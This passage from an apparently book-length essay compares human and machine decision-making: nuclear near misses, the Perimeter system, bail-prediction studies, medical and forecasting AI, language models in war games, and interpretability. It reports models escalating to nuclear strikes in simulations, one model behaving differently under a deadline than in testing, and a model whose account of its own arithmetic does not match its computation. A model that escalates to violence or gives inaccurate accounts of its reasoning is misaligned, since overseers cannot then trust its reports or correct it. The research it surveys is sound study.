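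In the Bengal famine of 1943 and the Rwandan genocide of 1994, warnings reached people who had other priorities and would not themselves suffer if they ignored them. Bengal was under British rule, and officials in India repeatedly asked London for grain. The War Cabinet wanted the ships for the war and sent much less than they requested. The official inquiry put the death toll at about 1.5 million, and the economist Amartya Sen later estimated about 3 million. In Rwanda, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force, reported an informant's warning in January 1994 of a plan to exterminate the Tutsi minority. UN headquarters forbade him to seize the plotters' weapons. After the killing began in April, the Security Council voted to cut his force to about 270 people. Most estimates of the dead lie between 500,000 and 800,000, and the Rwandan government's is higher.

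### Sen on famine and democracy

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Amartya Sen observes that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. India had famines until the end of British rule and has had none on that scale since independence in 1947, although it remained very poor for decades and had several severe droughts. Sen gives two reasons, neither of which depends on how intelligent ministers are. A government that faces elections expects to lose office if voters starve, and a free press and an opposition warn it early of shortages. Mao's government had neither this incentive nor these warnings.

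Critics of Sen's claim have proposed counterexamples, such as the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67 and Niger in 2005. His defenders can usually answer that the country was not a functioning democracy or that the crisis was not a full famine, which protects the claim but makes it harder to test. Elections do less to prevent deaths from chronic hunger. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India's death rate in ordinary years was so much higher than China's that the difference killed more people roughly every eight years than China's famine did.

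If famines come mainly from rulers who do not answer to the hungry, an AI system that nobody could dismiss would recreate the conditions for famine. Supporters of a handover can reply that rulers need the threat of dismissal only because they have interests of their own, and that a system whose only aim was to prevent hunger would not need it. This reply works only if people can establish that this is the system's only aim.

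### What people have done well

Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, the disease still infected 10 to 15 million people a year. Health workers had been trying to vaccinate whole populations, but they found they could stop an outbreak with far less vaccine by isolating each patient and vaccinating everyone the patient had met. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War.

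Governments also acted quickly to protect the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Every UN member state has since ratified it, and together they have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controls. The UN's scientific panel estimated in 2022 that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

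Other improvements came from many decisions rather than one treaty. The UN estimates that 93 of every 1,000 children died before age five in 1990, and 37 in 2022. Alex de Waal, who studies famine, estimated in 2015 that great famines had killed more than 900,000 people a year on average in the century before 1980, and about 75,000 a year since. Famine has returned in the past few years, notably in Sudan, where war led to it.

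These successes involved easier problems than many that governments face. Doctors could count smallpox cases and chemists could measure ozone, so people could see whether a policy was working. Almost nobody gained from smallpox, and manufacturers found substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons. Governments have done much worse at cutting carbon dioxide emissions, which costs more and takes longer to bring benefits.

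### Four nuclear near misses

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The reason may be good judgement or luck, and the best available evidence of which it was comes from the closest calls.

The first involved no warning computer. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet submarine B-59 carried one nuclear torpedo. Its crew had endured extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. On 27 October, American ships dropped signalling charges, about as powerful as hand grenades, to make the submarine surface. To an officer inside, they felt like "sledgehammers on a metal barrel". The crew's orders allowed them to use the torpedo if an attack holed the hull, according to conference material reproduced in Daily Kos' *National Security Archive* (2003).

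B-59 surfaced that night with flat batteries. Searchlights blinded its captain, Valentin Savitsky, while aircraft flew low overhead and fired past the boat. He thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, according to accounts collected by the National Security Archive (2022). A signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below at once. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the conning tower. He saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the torpedo officer. None of the men who described the order had witnessed the exchange on the tower, and one of them commanded a different submarine. Arkhipov never publicly mentioned the order or his part in stopping it.

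Whether an automatic rule would have led to firing here depends on its wording. A machine that followed the reported orders would not have fired, because the hull was intact, and on this point it would have done better than Savitsky. But a machine told to fire when under attack might have counted the explosions and gunfire as an attack.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command in Colorado that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The usual explanation, given in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion and says that software for testing NORAD's computers got into the live display, a failure NORAD could not reproduce. Ten fighters took off, as did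 the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without him on board. In a much-repeated story, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning saying that 2,200 missiles were coming. The timing does not fit this alarm, which began shortly before nine in the morning according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the response in a memo to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. They judged the alarm false in under six minutes. According to other records published by the National Security Archive, however, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an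 attack was under way. Brown also had an interest in reassuring Carter. In either account, a rule to fire whenever the display showed a mass attack would have started a nuclear war. Also requiring confirmation from the satellites or radars would have prevented this.

NORAD's computers constantly sent messages giving the number of incoming missiles, normally "000", partly to check that the circuits worked. On 3 June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later, 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The sensors had detected nothing, according to a Pentagon fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, it happened again,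 and the crews started their engines again.

A rule tied to the display would have triggered retaliation against missiles that did not exist, and again, checking the sensors would have prevented this. But people with a checklist may also follow it even when they believe it is leading them to the wrong action. A Senate report found that on 3 June every command post was convinced the data were false, yet the Pentagon's duty officer still raised the alert level, and the episode lasted 33 minutes.

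In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a satellite system the Soviet Union had brought into service that year. The computer reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Physics Today recounts that he also distrusted the new system and that the ground radars showed nothing. He reported a false alarm. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) traces the likely cause to high clouds over a missile base in Montana, which reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. Petrov later said that the investigators tried to blame him rather than admit that the system had flaws.

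Sunlight had triggered the satellite warning, so a launch based on it alone would have been a response to an attack that wasn't happening. It is less clear that Petrov himself prevented a war. Several levels of command stood between him and any launch, and Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* notes that people still debate how close such incidents came to war. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) that commanders did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles. If they kept to that rule, they would not have launched, whatever Petrov had said, because radar showed no missiles.

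His reasoning would also have failed in 1979, when the screens showed the huge attack he thought a real war would begin with, and only the satellites and radars showed otherwise. In all three computer alarms, the most reliable protection was a second, independent source of information, which a program can consult as well as a person can. People added the ability to doubt a warning for reasons that no programmer had written down, such as the newness of the equipment.

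Brown told Carter in 1980 that another malfunction might someday cause a false alert, but that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible response. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the incidents, thinks this was too optimistic. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, a false alarm during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test might have led more nervous officers to launch bombers or worse. Peter Huessy, a defence consultant who supports land-based missiles, uses the Senate's findings in his article *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* to deny that false warnings nearly led to war. The record fits both positions, because the safeguards worked but were never tested in the conditions that worry Sagan.

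### Perimeter

The Soviet Union handed part of the decision to launch a retaliatory nuclear strike to a machine. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, came into service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) describes how it worked, based on the account of Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build it. In a crisis, officials would first switch it on. Its sensors would then monitor for the ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If they detected an attack, the system would try to contact the political and military leaders, and if nobody answered, it would determine that retaliation was due. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos.

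People who knew the system disagree about whether those officers had a real choice. The journalist David Hoffman called them a "human firewall", but he told ABC News that others expected well-drilled soldiers to release the rockets without hesitation. One former Soviet general said that the Soviets had considered a fully automatic trigger and abandoned it as too dangerous, while other former officials said that it had been deployed for use only in crises (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that nobody would need to push a button. When they asked whether an earthquake could set off the system, he answered that it was not on.

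On his account, the main safeguard was the off switch, and people would give it up in a crisis, when mistakes are most likely. Yet Perimeter may also have made war less likely. Hoffman said its purpose was to relieve the pressure on ageing leaders. If they knew retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they could wait to see whether a warning was real instead of firing within minutes. Delegating a decision in this way can protect people from their own haste while exposing them to the machine's errors. Nobody can say which effect was larger, because no crisis is known to have tested the system. Perimeter may still exist, and according to a Russian news headline reproduced in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, it has been modernised.

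### The missing comparison

In the dispute over AI, people who think humans govern badly cite 1914 and Mao, and people who trust human judgement cite smallpox and Petrov. Because each side chooses its cases, neither list can be used to calculate how often people decide well. The well-known near misses are also a selected group. In 1979 and 1980 American command centres held more than 3,000 conferences about real signals from their sensors, nearly all of which were harmless, and the few alarms that became famous are the ones that went furthest wrong.

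Eighty-one years without nuclear war are also weaker evidence of a low risk than they seem. If the chance of such a war were one in a thousand each year, the probability of avoiding one for that long would be about 92 per cent. If the chance were ten times higher, at one in a hundred, the probability would still be about 44 per cent, so the record cannot easily distinguish the two. The record also has a survivorship bias. People can study Arkhipov's and Petrov's decisions because neither incident led to nuclear war, whereas a failure on the largest scale might have left few historians to study it.

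The record gives even less direct evidence about how a machine would do instead. The programs that raised the false alarms did narrow jobs with old equipment, so it would be unfair to judge a 2026 model by them. Such a model could compare several sensors at once and might well notice that five missiles make no sense as a first strike. But nobody has a recording of a real mass attack to train or test it on, so a system that called every alarm false could get a perfect score on past alarms. Human officers have no experience of such an attack either, but a thousand copies of one model would probably all make the same mistake, whereas when Savitsky made his, another man on the same tower saw the situation differently.

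In the political cases, it is even harder to compare what people decided with what AI systems would have done. In July 1914, each of the five great powers would probably have had its own AI system serving its government, and better calculation on all sides might have led to a settlement or to faster mobilisation. Historians cannot test which would have happened, but researchers can give people and machines the same invented crisis, and have begun to do so by putting language models into war games.

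## What experiments show when people and machines face the same decisions

War games are hard to score because nobody can say which move in an invented crisis was right. Seventy years ago, psychologists began comparing people with mechanical methods on questions whose answers could be checked, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The "machine" in those studies was usually a formula that anyone could work out by hand.

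### Simple rules against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions from facts about a person. A clinician reads the file, perhaps conducts an interview, and forms a judgement. A statistical rule gives each fact a fixed weight and adds up the results. Meehl found about twenty studies that had used both methods to predict outcomes such as success at college, recovery from mental illness or a return to crime. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinician or better.

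William Grove and colleagues compared rules with experts again in 2000, using 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average the rules were about 10 per cent more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the rules did clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the experts in 6 to 16 per cent, while the rest were close to ties. Experience did not help the experts catch up, and they did relatively worse when they had interview data. Because of the near-ties, replacing experts with a formula would often save money without improving the predictions.

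A formula that uses a handful of facts can match someone who has spent years on the job, partly because it gives the same answer to the same file every time. People are less consistent. Daniel Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that experienced radiologists who see the same chest X-ray twice contradict themselves about a fifth of the time.

Inconsistency can outweigh the advantage of knowing more, as an invented example shows. Suppose a formula's estimates of how long patients will stay in hospital are typically off by 3 days because it lacks some relevant facts. A doctor who knows more would be off by only 2.5 days if she weighed the facts the same way every time. But her weighting shifts when she is tired or has just seen an alarming case, which adds a separate error of 2 days. The squares of independent errors add, so her typical error is √(2.5² + 2²), or about 3.2 days,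 which is slightly more than the formula's.

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested this explanation with 29 clinicians who had judged from personality tests whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built a formula to imitate each clinician. Each formula contained only that clinician's own habits of judgement, but it was usually more accurate than the clinician because it applied them consistently.

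Meehl also described a case in which people should overrule the formula. Suppose a rule correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema on most Friday nights, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the rule. In practice, people have to distinguish a fact as decisive as a broken leg from a detail that only feels important, and courts are a good place to test how well they do this.

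### The New York bail study

Shortly after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' predictions with a program's, using the records of about 758,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

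The researchers' program combined many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. It learned from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. In New York it mainly predicted whether defendants would fail to appear in court, because state law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. The researchers use "crime" largely as shorthand for failure to appear. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the program ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released missed court.

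Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a policy in which the program ranked all defendants by predicted risk and released them, starting with the safest, until it had released as many as the judges had. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7 per cent with no more people in jail. Alternatively, the policy could jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. Violent crime fell too, and the researchers found that a policy could make these gains while reducing racial disparities.

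These figures depend on solving the selective labels problem. The records show what defendants did after a judge released them, but nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose two men have identical files, and the judge jails the one who threatens a witness in the courtroom. The program has only the files, so it can't distinguish between the men. If researchers assume the jailed man would have behaved like the released one, they will make the program's policy look safer than it is.

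Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of this problem because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. If a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, the program can take the lenient judge's 90 and select for jail the 10 it rates riskiest. The lenient judge actually released the other 80, so the records show whether each of them missed court. If fewer of them did than among the strict judge's 80, the program chose better than the strict judge while jailing the same number of people.

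This method works only for defendants whom a more lenient judge has already released. To simulate the policy for the whole city, the researchers had to estimate the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom judges had released, and then check how wrong those estimates could be before the gains disappeared. The projected cuts therefore come from a well-tested simulation, and no court has yet tried the policy. Judges may also have had aims that the program left out, such as keeping a single mother at home with her children, although the researchers tested several such aims and still found gains. Despite these limits, the study is some of the best evidence that a machine can make better decisions than officials with real power over people's lives.

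### Judges who override the algorithm

A program that outperforms judges in theory might still work best when a judge can correct it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where judges received a risk score and a recommendation but made the final decision. The data cover October 2016 to March 2020, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

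A judge who releases more people than the algorithm advises may be willing to accept more risk rather than predicting badly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had if it released the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

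The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They were about as old and experienced as the rest and had similar politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and for defendants with similar files, so the economists think they made better use of information that was not in the files. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the other judges attached more importance to race and other demographic facts. The other judges also overreacted when a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. They then jailed more low-risk people, with no measurable fall in misconduct.

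Most of the judges mistakenly thought they saw what Meehl called broken legs, unusual facts that justify overriding a formula, and only a few identified real ones. A court could let only the skilled judges override the algorithm, but it would first need many cases to measure their skill. It would also have to explain to defendants why some judges could consider their circumstances and others could not.

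Judges also use algorithms for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same economists, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases with and without a recommendation and found that advice to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. She suggests that such advice lowers a judge's risk of blame, because the judge can point to it if a release goes badly.

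The effect across a whole court system may be much smaller. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research in several fields, concludes that algorithmic aids have had a "modest or nonexistent" effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is compatible with Albright's result, because most cases are not borderline. It also means that buying the software is not enough for a court to achieve the gains in the New York simulation.

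### People and AI working together

Bail judges are not unusual in this respect. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It expressed the differences in standard deviations so that results on different scales could be combined. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

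The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI system did better alone. When people did better, the two together outperformed either alone, by 0.46 on average. When the system did better, adding people made its results worse, by 0.54. One group of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI system 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. On identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the system again scored 73, and the two together reached 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to trust the machine only if they are good at the task themselves.

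Teams did worse when choosing among fixed options than when creating something, such as a text or an image. Giving people the AI system's explanation or its degree of confidence made no significant difference, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that explanations will help people catch the system's errors. People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the cases, and they sometimes relied on the system too much (automation bias) and sometimes too little.

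As AI systems improve, human involvement will lower accuracy in more decisions. But the experiments measured only accuracy and similar scores. A human check may be worth keeping even if it lowers accuracy, provided it prevents a rare disaster or gives a patient someone to complain to. Average accuracy over a few hundred bird photographs would not show either benefit. Only three of the experiments assigned people and machines separate parts of a task in advance. In those three, teams did slightly better than people or machines alone, but there was too little data to rule out chance.

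### Medical diagnosis

In some medical tests, language models have widened the gap between machines working alone and people assisted by them. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave difficult written cases to 50 American doctors. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for doctors with their usual reference sources and 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone. Many of the doctors who had GPT-4 made little use of it.

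In 2025 Microsoft researchers tested a diagnostic system on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system runs a language model through several simulated roles. It asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis, which is closer to a doctor's work than reading a finished summary. It diagnosed up to 85.5 per cent of the cases correctly, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20 per cent on a sample of them. The doctors could not consult colleagues, books or search engines. The journal also chooses rare and puzzling cases, which a general practitioner who mostly sees common conditions has little practice diagnosing. The comparison is therefore good evidence about hard cases but weak evidence about routine care.

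Tests with real patients show smaller but more useful gains. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI in 2025 to test a tool that read clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent doctors. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries. OpenAI helped run the study of its own model, which is a reason for others to repeat it.

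The strongest trial so far involved more than 100,000 women in a Swedish breast cancer screening programme. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, software scored the scans for half the women, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores, which cut the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, compare rates of cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones that the screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The software determined only how many radiologists read each scan, and radiologists still decided which women to call back.

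The results are worse when patients use the system. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,300 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of the cases. People who used those models named one in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. Those using the models often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The best models are now stronger than any in these studies, but a stronger model does not help much if the user leaves out an important symptom.

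Even diagnosis involves value judgments. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes differences between doctors and formulas largely to how much evidence each required before calling a patient ill. A formula that calls more people ill will miss fewer cancers but send more healthy people for biopsies. Whether that is better depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the review leaves to be judged for each condition.

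### Forecasting

Forecasting tests have an advantage over medical cases because the answer to a question about next month cannot have been in a model's training data. They are also closer to the work of government, since ministers constantly rely on forecasts of matters such as inflation or what a neighbouring army will do.

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, has run tournaments for AI systems since 2024. A team of its professional forecasters did better than the best systems in every quarter up to the middle of 2025. But in the site's open summer 2025 cup, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants. Most entrants were amateurs, and the scoring rewards frequent updates, which a program can make every day more easily than a person can.

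The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of how well people and machines predict events. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives 70 per cent to an event that occurs scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported an average of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model it had tested. It extended the trend and expected models to catch up around the end of 2026, with a wide margin of error. Laboratories have released much more capable models since, so the 2025 results are poor evidence of who is ahead now.

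A forecast is only part of a decision. Forecasters usually predict what will happen, but a minister deciding whether to raise interest rates needs to know what would happen under each choice. She will see the outcome of only the one she makes. This is the selective labels problem again, but without a second judge whose similar cases could indicate what the other choice would have led to.

### Language models in invented wars

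In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for fourteen simulated days. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, some built up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are several generations old, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

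Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate version with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

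At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, a side threatened a strategic strike, an attack on the enemy's homeland. No model in any game chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, though losing models sometimes reduced their violence. The opponent backed down after only a quarter of the nuclear moves.

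Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one case and a large nuclear campaign in another, but both became all-out war under a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, to imitate accidents and disobedience. The rule changed at least one move in 86 per cent of the games, so the design caused some of the escalation. But things often went wrong in the real crises of 1962 and 1979, so a player that avoids total war only when nothing goes wrong is not very safe.

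GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently in games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every game to the other models. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 per cent of the games. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have called it the safest of the three models. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the two effects.

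These figures are not a reliable estimate of how often AI systems would start nuclear wars. They come from only 21 games, and the instructions gave one side a risk-tolerant leader and sometimes warned that an opportunity might not come again. A model may also have treated the exercise as a game to win, as a person might destroy a city in a board game without being dangerous in real life. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

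The tournament also had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have done better. The nearest evidence comes from other games. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, studied the records of war games that American officials and officers played during the Cold War. He found in 2018 that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when the scenario pushed them towards it. Their scenarios and rules differed from the tournament's, and they knew that colleagues were watching. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with language models in the same invented crisis between the United States and China, which included no nuclear options. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues put it more cautiously, saying that the models' responses can be more aggressive and that they shift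 when the scenario changes.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of Payne's tournament. The closest later work is the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and Scale AI, a company that tests models. Their experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 multiple-choice questions. They asked eight models every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

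In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons from 8 per cent of the time (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 per cent (Zhipu's GLM). Nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini was the most likely to avoid escalation altogether, at 58 per cent, and also the most likely to use a nuclear weapon, at 1.9 per cent. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. For three models, adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices.

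| Study | Set-up | Nuclear escalation | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | Five models, eight invented countries | Nuclear use in rare cases | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues, 2024 | Models and 214 experts, US–China crisis | No nuclear options | Less aggressive than the models, by Payne's account |
| Payne, 2026 | Three models, 21 games | Tactical use in 95 per cent of games | None |
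| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | Eight models, about 380,000 answers | Threat or use in 8 to 23 per cent of escalation answers | None |

The very different rates in the two newest studies cannot be compared directly because they count different things. A low rate of nuclear use in a questionnaire can mean a high chance of at least one use in a long crisis. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players together had about 30 chances per game to use a nuclear weapon. If a model used one 1.9 per cent of the time and each choice were independent, the probability of at least one use in 30 choices would be 1 − 0.981³⁰, or about 44 per cent. Real choices in a crisis are not independent, since one side's strike makes the other's more likely.

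The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that makes models vary their output. A government could get steadier answers by changing the setting, but that alone would not make them right. Jensen's team also cites a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. Meehl's formulas beat experts largely because they treated the same facts the same way every time, an advantage language models have not shown on questions of nuclear war.

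### From scored decisions to disputed ones

Bail decisions have three features that make them unusually well suited to a machine and that decisions to go to war lack. The law specifies what the judge should try to prevent, there are hundreds of thousands of cases, and the court learns within months whether a released defendant came back.

The number of cases limits what a good record can prove. If a system has made no disastrous error in *n* similar decisions, and *n* is large, people can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of disastrous error is below roughly 3/*n*. After 300,000 bail decisions without a disastrous error, they could rule out a rate above one in 100,000. After four nuclear alarms without one, the exact calculation would rule out only rates above about 53 per cent. The bail record would not lower that figure, because bail decisions are not similar to decisions about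 nuclear alarms.

A record can also mislead when an opponent is involved. In one of Payne's games, Claude's forecasts were good in ordinary conditions but failed on the turn that mattered most. GPT-5.2 had done what it announced for five turns in a row, and Claude predicted that it would carry on with conventional attacks, but it used nuclear weapons.

In the bail studies, somebody else had already decided how many people to jail, and the algorithm only chose which ones. A country facing an invasion has no such instruction to give a system. A system told to minimise deaths over the next year might recommend surrender, while one told to preserve independence might recommend fighting for a decade, even if both forecast the course of the war perfectly. Better prediction helps a government achieve its aims, but it would not settle citizens' disagreements about what those aims should be.

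Supporters of delegation can fairly reply that people lack this evidence too. No general has a record of deciding correctly whether to fight a nuclear war. Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 political experts over about two decades and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical methods. If success on ordinary decisions is weak evidence of a machine's judgement in a rare crisis, it is weak evidence of a minister's too. Rare decisions also depend partly on common questions, on which a system could build up a long public record. For example, whether to send troops depends partly on whether a bridge will hold, whether an ally will vote for sanctions and how long fuel supplies will last.

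This reply shows that human judgement can't be presumed reliable in a crisis. It is a strong reason to consult a system with a good forecasting record, and to have officials explain themselves when they depart from its forecasts. It is a weaker reason to let the system make the decision, because somebody still has to choose which questions to ask and how much weight to give each answer, and neither people nor machines have a record showing that they do this well. A government that also handed over these choices would have no experimental evidence that the system made them better than people do.

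## What tests of models show about how far their reasons can be known

A newcomer with no record can earn some trust by explaining her reasoning to people who can judge it. An AI system that has never dealt with a war or a financial collapse might earn some trust the same way. If ministers could find out why it recommended a course of action, they would not have to rely only on its past results. Researchers have three ways to find out, which are to ask the model, read its chain of thought, or examine the computation inside it.

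### Why the numbers explain so little

In the formulas that Meehl compared with clinicians, somebody assigned a meaning to each weight. If a parole formula adds three points for each previous conviction, anyone can see how much convictions count. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody assigned any of them such a meaning. Knowing how developers trained the model is also not enough to predict how it will behave in a new situation, because many different sets of weights would do equally well in training but behave differently there.

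Models are hard to understand partly because of their scale, but also because they seem to represent more concepts than they have numbers at any one step. They can do this because each concept is a pattern spread across many numbers. A toy model with only two internal numbers could represent "spider" as (1, 0), "tax" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "Paris" as (−0.5, −0.87). If the first number is −0.5, the model could be processing either tax or Paris. If both are active at once, their patterns add up to (−1, 0), which is the opposite of the pattern for spider. A real model has thousands of numbers at each step, and nobody has a complete list of its patterns.

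### Asking the model

In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the one. Its training text contains many explanations of that kind, and nothing in training forced the model's account to match its own arithmetic.

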